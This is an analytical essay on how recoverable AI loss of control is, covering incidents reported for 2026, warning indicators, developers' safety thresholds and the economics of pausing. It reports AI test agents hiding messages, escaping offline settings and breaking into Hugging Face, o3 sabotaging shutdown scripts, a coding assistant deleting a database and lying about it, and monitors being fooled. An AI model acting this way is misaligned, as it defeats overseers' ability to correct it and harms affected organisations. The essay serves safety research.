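Recovery times also vary from one incident to the next. If they vary as widely as the waiting times between random events, it takes about 17 incidents in each of two periods to detect a doubling of the average recovery time with reasonable confidence. The incidents must also be comparable, and official lists of loss-of-control indicators might help settle what counts as an incident.

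Developers have published dates for some individual incidents, but these do not yet form a series of recovery times. A series built from them would be biased towards short times, because an incident that nobody has noticed has no recorded recovery time. Better searches could make recovery appear to slow down by finding old incidents that earlier searches missed. New monitoring could shorten the measured times even while the agents were becoming harder to contain.

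### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service and to reach the internet, although many were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

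The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. Staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and restarted the security tests. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find answers to tests they could not solve. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

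The length of the delay depends on which event starts the clock:

| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| First message left by an agent | 12 May | 68 |
| First unintended internet access | 26 May | 54 |
| Alert that did not lead to a halt | 27 June | 22 |
| Agents regain access after the repair | 8 July | 11 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 8 |

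Anthropic's cases took longer to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI announced its involvement, and reported three intrusions into other organisations' systems, found in a review of past tests. In August the company found a fourth, from January. In its September assessment of the four, Anthropic explains that its models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile found a separate case in its own testing of an Anthropic model.

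These events are good evidence that developers could still recover from incidents of this size. OpenAI stopped the agents, isolated the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. None of Anthropic's models tried to hide what it had done, and one stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that, in another case, OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped its test environment.

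The incidents also exposed weaknesses in recovery. OpenAI's first repair failed within days. Axios reports that the agents could read hundreds of stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool, so a tool meant to give warning was partly within their reach. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed its most serious case because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors with this weakness would be less reliable when a model's reasoning was misleading.

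Working out what a warning means can also take time. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, though earlier reports had described milder forms.

Containing these incidents does not show that AI development as a whole is still recoverable, since a spaceship past the point of no return can still respond to its controls. The incidents also happened under unusual conditions, with safeguards deliberately reduced for testing. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says its own cases would not have occurred if the test environments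 had been isolated as intended.

The incidents also do not show a trend towards less control. Anthropic recreated parts of its most serious case and found that the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, while two newer models took comparable actions in about 30%. This improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

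The prosecutor's fallacy applies here as well. The May messages look like an obvious warning because people now know what happened in July. Judging how good a warning they were requires counting similar oddities that came to nothing. Anthropic's wider search gives some idea of how many there might be. Its first pass flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts for possible signs of internet access, and a closer review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. A rule that halted work at every such sign would have produced an enormous number of false alarms.

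Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, both independent research groups, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the observations in May, the alert in June and the detection on 19 July, which matter most for measuring response times.

OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule accepts more unnecessary pauses in exchange for fewer missed incidents, and a short pause in a test does little harm. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But a check against a past incident doesn't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms, or show how well they would detect an unfamiliar incident.

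### Why the last warning may come too late

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a term that suggests there is still time to respond. Whether there is depends on how long a response takes and how fast the danger grows. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a dangerous quantity doubles every two months and an effective response takes a year. The edge is then at one sixty-fourth of the level that causes catastrophe. If visible incidents begin at one eighth of that level, the first one comes six months after the edge. With a doubling time of four months, it would come exactly at the edge, and only slower growth or a quicker response would leave time to act on the warning.

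The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point in an interview that Gardels describes in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Russell says that before people lose control, they pass a transition that is much harder to perceive, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of control. Most of the people he talks to think this transition has already happened. This is an informal report of opinion, but if solving the problem of control is the only way to avoid the catastrophe, the transition is the edge as defined here.

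Russell also recalls the head of an AI company saying that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Waiting for one would be safe only if it were certain to happen while there was still time to respond, and chance alone makes that doubtful. If large incidents become possible six months before the edge and then occur at random, once a year on average, there is a 61% chance that none will happen before the edge. Incidents would continue afterward, and might become more frequent, so the one that persuaded governments to act could easily come too late.

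## What do AI measurements and expert forecasts say about the distance to the edge?

Visible incidents may come too late to act on, so researchers and developers also look for quantities that change earlier. Because nobody can measure the distance to the edge directly, they measure a *proxy*, such as the number of times AI systems have deceived their operators, the share of AI research done by AI, or the speed at which models improve. A proxy helps only if it changes with that distance in a known way.

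### Watching for listed behaviours

During the Cold War, intelligence services wanted to detect an attack before any missile left the ground. They listed the preparations an enemy would have to make and watched for them, a method known as indications and warning. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply this method to AI.

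In their framework, an *indicator* is a behaviour that would suggest progress towards a loss of control, and an *indication* is a documented case of an AI system showing that behaviour. They chose seven indicators after discussions with AI companies and researchers: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, drift in a model's behaviour over time, and goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal the designers did not intend). Most have signs that staff can monitor. For example, unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permissions may show that a system is acquiring resources.

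All seven have already produced indications. In 79 of 100 trials in one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models but did not eliminate it. In 2025, a coding assistant in real use deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that nobody could restore the data.

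Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sort such evidence into warning levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
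| 5 | Compromised control mechanisms, ineffective corrections, and harm at scale |

They also draw a line above which systems can't return to a safe state without destructive measures. Level 5 must lie above it, since corrections no longer work there. The line resembles an edge, but the criteria for the lower levels don't measure the distance to it. They record what AI systems have done and give little information about how quickly people could undo it.

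The deleted database incident is hard to assign to a single level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in it, and it also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it meets most of the main criteria for Level 4. But it was isolated and people quickly contained it, which fits Level 2.

They take no position on the current level, and the incidents of 2026 would be hard to place because the agents were in controlled tests, as at Level 1, but broke into real companies' systems. The level also depends on how much people use AI. If use grows tenfold while incidents per use halve, there will be five times as many incidents, and the level may rise even though each system has become easier to control.

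### Degrees of loss of control

Incidents also differ in how much harm they do and how hard it is to stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two scales. *Severity* covers how many people an event affects and how badly, while *persistence* is the difficulty of interrupting the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

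- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic cost stays below the level at which US agencies treat an event as a national one.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but containment is possible.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, for instance human extinction.

Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both scales, so persistence does not directly measure recoverability, despite its name. They also warn that the boundaries between the degrees are not exact. The degrees classify an event by how it turns out. Strict loss of control belongs to the failure set, while a bounded event is one that people can still contain, so someone in the middle of an event could not tell which it was without knowing whether containment would work. Stix and colleagues estimate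 neither the likelihood of any scenario nor the capability it would require, so their taxonomy does not measure the distance to the edge in late 2026.

They also describe a *state of vulnerability*, which is closer to something an observer could check, because people can at least list what AI systems have access to. Society is in this state when AI systems have, or could obtain on their own, enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as a trigger occurs, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state eventually unless it manages the pressures to deploy AI more carefully, and it would then have to prevent triggers indefinitely. If the chance of a trigger were 1% a year, the chance of at least one within a century would be 63%. Whether a vulnerable society is still recoverable therefore depends on whether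 it can keep reducing that chance, contain the event, or take back the access.

### Automation and the oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI's role in AI research. They include test scores, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, the share of spending that goes to computing power, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. Chan and colleagues wanted this range because test scores can show that full automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

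The most relevant idea in their work for recoverability is the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by providing better tools for checking. Suppose a laboratory's AI systems produce work that needs 100 hours of review a day, and its staff supply all 100. If the need doubles every four months and the supply doubles every year, after a year the laboratory will need 800 hours a day and have 200, though its research output might look excellent throughout.

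Measures of automation were high by late 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, so they can barely measure further gains. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that early in the year Claude carried out almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, but by August it carried out about a quarter, under human supervision.

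The evidence on oversight is more mixed. One proposed metric is how often an organisation's monitors catch a system that has been instructed to sabotage its work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion holds only while models plan in a form that monitors can read.

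Tests for misalignment, another of the metrics, are becoming harder to trust. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. In that study, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that behaved well only when it recognised an alignment test could score better while becoming harder to control.

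Chan and colleagues' most direct measure of the gap compares the share of AI-generated work that proves defective across different levels of human review. It takes more effort than the other metrics they recommend to companies for tracking oversight.

### Thresholds and margins in developers' policies

Developers have built safety policies around some of these measurements. Anthropic describes its original policy, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. The policy was meant for risks that did not yet exist but might emerge quickly.

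Other companies watch for different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's policy covers whether models can do AI research autonomously and notice when someone is monitoring them. Google DeepMind considers whether a model could undermine human control, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy.

A threshold needs a safety margin because a model can cross it between tests and safeguards take time to install. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards for a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. The distance required depends on the pace of progress. Suppose capability doubles every four months, the company tests every three months, and new safeguards take six months. Capability can then grow almost fivefold in the nine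 months between the last test that shows the model is far enough from the threshold and the day the new safeguards work, so the margin must be about that large.

The old policy also specified when to stop. It matched capability levels with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic can still pause, so the control set is unchanged, but crossing a threshold no longer commits it to pausing. Under a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic relies more on risk reports, which it publishes with some redactions and aims to have outside experts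 review.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic split an earlier threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Rodriguez describes the current acceleration threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. A speed-up counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it. By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

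Of all the proxies, this one has the clearest link to recoverability, because a faster pace leaves less time for a correction.

Outside reviewers found fault with Anthropic's assessments twice in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the acceleration that could occur before full automation. A feedback loop can speed up a great deal while people still do part of the work.

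In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence. Its public report put the speed-up below two (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026), but according to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR said in its November review that the report had understated the acceleration. "Below two" would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2, which would have left much more time to prepare.

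METR's October estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, also left it uncertain whether the line at two had been crossed. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was 37% with the curve centred on the estimate, or 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval. With a measurement this imprecise, the company would have had to act at an estimate of about 1.6 to be 90% sure of not having crossed the line.

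The estimate also depends on which models are counted and how. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts it lower, at about 1.4, after allowing for the one-off gain that usually comes from a much larger training run like the one behind Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's conclusion rested mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.

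Even a precise measurement would leave open whether to compare a company's pace with its past pace or with what its pace would be in the same year without AI. Suppose the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is METR's rough estimate. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so the company has reached a factor of two by the first comparison but only 1.67 by the second.

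On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by thezvi, thought the threshold had apparently been crossed already. Rodriguez notes that the company said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do. A few days earlier, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

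It makes sense to act on an expectation when a response takes a long time, because a company that waits for the observation has less time left to respond. But a decision based on an expectation is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic could also meet the threshold without having crossed the edge. A company with excellent security and a readiness to stop might still recover at three times the old pace, while one with neither might be unable to recover even at 1.5 times.

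### Asking experts for a threshold

When measurements are lacking, analysts can ask experts. Careful analysts ask for a probability distribution instead of a single number. For an unknown threshold, each expert might give a low value that the threshold has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The analysts then fit a distribution to each expert's values and combine the distributions.

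How an analyst combines expert forecasts can matter as much as the forecasts themselves, for example when two experts estimate how many times more capable than today's systems an AI would have to be before people lost control of it.

| | Low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3 | 10 | 33 |
| Expert B | 300 | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| Average of their probabilities | 4 | 100 | 2,550 |
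| Average of their values, on a logarithmic scale | 30 | 100 | 330 |

Averaging two experts' probabilities keeps open the possibility that either expert is right, while averaging their values produces a compromise that neither believes. Both methods give a middle value of 100, but the chance that the threshold is below 30 is 47% when the probabilities are averaged and 5% when the values are. Anyone who wants to avoid an irreversible loss needs to know which method produced a combined forecast.

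Some analysts ask experts test questions whose answers the analysts already know, then give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as the experts said they would. For AI, analysts can't write test questions about past losses of control on this scale, because there haven't been any.

Climate scientists have used expert elicitation to study tipping points. Zickfeld and colleagues (2007) asked 12 experts about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards. Eight gave a probability clearly above zero that 4 °C of warming by 2100 would trigger a collapse, and three of those eight put it above 40%. Kriegler and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, let 43 scientists give probability ranges for five possible events. From these ranges, they calculated that the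 chance of triggering at least one event was at least 16% for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the 2000 level, and at least 56% for warming of more than 4 °C.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because the planet has not warmed that much, but later assessments show how much expert estimates can change. In 2008, Lenton and colleagues put the threshold for the West Antarctic ice sheet at 3 to 5 °C above late twentieth-century temperatures. In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues lowered it to a central estimate of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, with a range of 1 to 3 °C. They also removed Arctic summer sea ice from the earlier list of tipping elements, because it shrinks in step with warming and has no clear threshold.

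The climate experts could state their answers in degrees, but AI has no such scale, and experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

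### Forecasts in public debate

The best-known forecasts about AI rarely come from such procedures. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large international group of experts published in February, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at recognising tests, so evaluators might miss dangerous capabilities. That judgement is now ten months old, and *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already explained in October 2025 that one report a year was not enough.

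Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, which came with a warning about the next six to twelve months. If that is the time until dangerous capabilities arrive, the edge comes earlier by the length of the response lag. A three-month lag would leave three to nine months to begin a response. With a one-year lag, the edge would fall between March and September 2026, so it would already have passed or be passing as Amodei wrote.

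METR's November assessment led several researchers to expect superintelligence sooner. Rodriguez reports that Shlegeris now puts the chance of AI companies building it within a year at about one in three. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up, called the assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. These forecasts draw on the same assessment, so they add less to it than independent estimates would.

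The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts of this kind track the wrong quantity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations must change how they work to make full use of it. They also argue that a capable model does not automatically have power, because people decide what it may control and can use audits, monitoring and restrictions on access, as they do with other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, so that society can absorb whatever goes wrong.

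In the terms of viability theory, they believe that the control set is large and that danger grows slowly enough for people to use it. The acceleration at Anthropic is only partial evidence against this view, because an AI company can adopt its own tools far more easily than a hospital or a power grid operator can. Adoption may therefore be fast where companies build AI and slow almost everywhere else. Whether slow adoption elsewhere is enough to keep people safe depends on how much harm could start inside the AI companies.

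The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. In June 2025 Huang told reporters in Paris that safe and responsible development should happen in the open, and rejected almost everything Amodei had said about AI. Openness could help outsiders detect problems, but Huang's argument contains no estimate of how much time there is.

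### The same reading with a different edge

Most of these proxies describe AI systems, but the edge also depends on what people can do about those systems. Suppose tests in two countries both find that a dangerous quantity doubles every four months and has reached 10% of the level that causes a catastrophe. If the first country needs six months to correct it, the edge there is at 35% of that level, and there is still time. If the second needs two years, the edge there is at 1.6%, and it is too late.

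Chin and colleagues describe more fully what correction requires. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and parts of the system that do not work against one another. Incident counts give some information about sensing, and permission lists give some about intervening, but none of the proxies measures how quickly a government could decide.

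Whether there is control also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A company might control its own model while the government has no effective control over the company. A company could also lose control of a test while everything outside the test continues as usual. A single measure of the distance to the edge would hide these differences.

No one has checked any of these proxies against a known crossing. Doctors can trust a blood test because they have compared its results with what later happened to patients. For AI, the nearest available comparison is with small losses of control, which Chin and colleagues argue can happen with systems far below superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 allow one such comparison, and the audits did poorly. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as its models later showed. Even a proxy that did better would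 have been tested only on losses that people could reverse.

People can measure some of their means of correction through rehearsals. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss of control, and the exercises revealed a large gap in how well participants understood the consequences. Similar exercises could give a rough estimate of the response lag by timing how long officials and companies take to recognise a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

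## What does it cost to stop too early or too late?

Measurements, forecasts and rehearsals can narrow the range where the edge might be, but someone still has to choose where in that range to stop. The best choice depends on how likely the edge is to be at each point in it, and on how bad it would be to stop too early or too late.

### A stopping rule

Suppose AI development can stop at any level x, and each unit of progress is worth 1. The edge is at an unknown level. Let F(x) be the probability that it lies below x, and f(x) the density of that probability. Crossing the edge forfeits all the gains and causes a further harm L. On average, stopping at x is then worth

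V(x) = (1 − F(x)) x − F(x) L.

Now consider a small step beyond x, for a society that has not yet crossed. The step earns 1 per unit. It also carries a chance of f(x)/(1 − F(x)) per unit, called the *hazard rate*, of crossing the edge and losing x + L. The two balance where

f(x)/(1 − F(x)) = 1/(x + L).

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give a more general version, which they credit to Tsur and Zemel (1994). Progress should stop where the gain from a little more of it equals the hazard rate times the damage.

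For example, suppose the edge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and L is 50. The hazard rate at x is 1/(100 − x), so the best level x satisfies 100 − x = x + 50, which gives x = 25.

| Stopping level | Chance of crossing | Expected value | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 25 | 25% | 6.25 | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 60% | −6 | 12.25 |
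| 100 | 100% | −50 | 56.25 |

The shortfall grows with the square of the distance from the best level, 25, so stopping 15 too early is as bad as stopping 15 too late. But there is more room to overshoot than to undershoot. Going to 100 misses the best level by 75, while never starting misses it by 25, so the shortfall from going to 100 is nine times as large.

With this prior, the best level is (100 − L)/2, falling to 0 once L reaches 100. Misjudging L has more lopsided consequences than misjudging x. Stopping at 25 gives up 6.25 in expected value if L is really 0, but has an expected value of −231 if L is really 1,000. Even a 10% chance that L is 1,000 instead of 50 raises its average to 145, so the best level becomes 0.

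The best level also depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose the edge still lies at 50 on average, but the hazard rate is a constant 2% per unit. The rule then gives x + 50 = 50, so the best level is 0 instead of 25.

The rule can also fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the edge lies between 0 and 20, and a 50% chance that it lies beyond 100, the highest reachable level. The first step loses on average, so the rule recommends staying at 0. Yet going all the way to 100 is worth 25 on average, while stopping at 20 is worth −15, because it carries all of the risk for a fifth of the gain. Liski and Salanié exclude such cases by assuming that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises.

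The rule applies only to decisions about going further. If a society has reached 40 and knows that 40 is safe, retreating to 25 would give up 15 units and avoid no danger. This holds only if the society would know immediately that it had crossed a point of no return.

Moving in small steps does not necessarily help. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, models a resource such as a freshwater reservoir, which salt water will ruin if people draw too much. A sole owner who doesn't know the threshold should increase use once or not at all, and the more valuable the level already known to be safe, the smaller the increase should be. In the example, two steps of 12.5 carry the same 25% total risk as one step of 25 but delay half of the gain.

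Diekert's result assumes that taking a safe step doesn't reveal how far away the threshold is, and that overshooting it by a lot is no worse than overshooting it by a little. Arguing for gradual AI development therefore requires rejecting one of these assumptions, for instance by expecting warning signs along the way.

### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extremely high estimate of the loss from delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that every second of delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential human lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could simulate human minds.

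Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts all future lives should put reducing existential risk ahead of avoiding delay, even though delay also loses value. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion-year future is ten million years, so he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

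The balance changes if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would increase expected lifespan even with a 97% risk of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

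These figures compare launching now with never launching. Waiting for safer systems is often better than either. In the model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk, and safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year then cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, but it also reduces present people's 80% chance of benefiting by a fortieth, which is 2 points as well. The best delay is therefore short, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts it at 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the two delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

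The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for short delays. The 170,000 daily deaths come to 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. With the lower rate and no discounting, the same equations give a wait of about 11 years instead of 8.1 months. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

Whether a risk favours speed depends partly on whether people can influence it. In *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a review of economic models, Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) contrast an asteroid with carbon emissions. People who cannot prevent an asteroid impact tend to consume more beforehand, while people whose emissions raise the danger have a reason to hold back. The review notes exceptions that depend on people's preferences. AI development involves both kinds of risk, because people will go on dying of old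 age during a pause, while the danger from AI depends on how far development goes.

Delay also reduces income. If advanced AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave consumption about 8% lower in every later year. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs such gains against the risk of extinction. He first considers an AI that produces 10% growth but also a 1% risk of extinction each year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 8% gain, so the AI is worth using. At a 2% annual risk, the cost would be 12%, and it would be best to shut the AI down at once.

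As people grow richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, and society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

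Jones then considers a risk that people take only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption adds little. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would destroy.

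These models are easier to compare by how much one year of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. The figures below follow from their equations, and those for Jones assume that the initial risk is small.

| Model | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bostrom in 2003, all future lives | 0.0000001 |
| Jones, γ = 2, income only | 0.2 |
| Jones, γ = 2, income and half the death rate | 0.6 |
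| Jones, γ = 1.01, income only | 0.7 |
| Bostrom in 2026, present people only, 20% risk | 1.9 |

If the risk is 20% and a year of work removes a tenth of it, delay is worthwhile in all five rows. If the risk is 5% and a year removes a hundredth of it, the risk falls by only 0.05 percentage points, which justifies delay only in the first row. So people with very different views about future generations can agree on a delay that makes AI much safer, but they will disagree about one that achieves little. Nobody has measured how much safety a year of delay would bring.

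Jones's model leaves this benefit out. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

### How a pause can backfire

A pause can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways this could happen but gives no data on how likely they are. Three of them can be quantified.

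A developer that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful one. Suppose the leading developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a pause would cut this to 3%, and its closest rival's chance is 15%. The pause then reduces the overall risk only if the rival has less than a one in six chance of taking the lead.

Chips may also accumulate during a pause. If their supply doubles every year for three years, developers will have eight times as much computing power when the pause ends. Suppose some dangerous quantity rises in proportion to computing power and stood at one eighth of the failure level when the pause began. It could then reach that level almost as soon as the pause ended, leaving no time to respond. Limiting chip production during the pause would avoid this but would further reduce income.

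The third danger is a loss of credibility. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse the next one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pause will later be essential, and an early false alarm cuts the chance of getting it from 60% to 40%. The false alarm then adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which is as much as a year of delay removes in the most favourable case above.

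### What crossing the edge costs

In the worked example, L was half the largest possible gain. For extinction it could be far larger, because people would lose everything they already have. In Jones's model with γ = 2, extinction destroys 6 units of utility a year, while unlimited wealth would add only 1. If the largest possible gain is set to 100, L is then 600, and a first step is worth taking only if its hazard rate is below 0.17% per unit, compared with 2% when L is 50.

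Much of the harm comes from permanence. A loss of one unit a year that people can repair after ten years adds up to about 9 units at a discount rate of 2%, and with the uniform prior the best stopping level is about 45. If the loss lasts forever, the total at the same rate is 50 and the best level is 25. At a discount rate of 0.5%, a permanent loss adds up to 200 and the best level is 0.

Crossing the edge also ends the chance to correct mistakes. A society that stops at 10 can move on to 25 if it later learns that this is safe, but one that has crossed the edge may learn exactly where it was and be unable to use the knowledge.

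Extinction and a lasting loss of control are both permanent, but people can reasonably value them differently. For someone who counts all future lives, the two may be almost equally bad, since nearly all the value of the future is lost in both. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction might not qualify under this definition if AI systems survived and fulfilled that potential.

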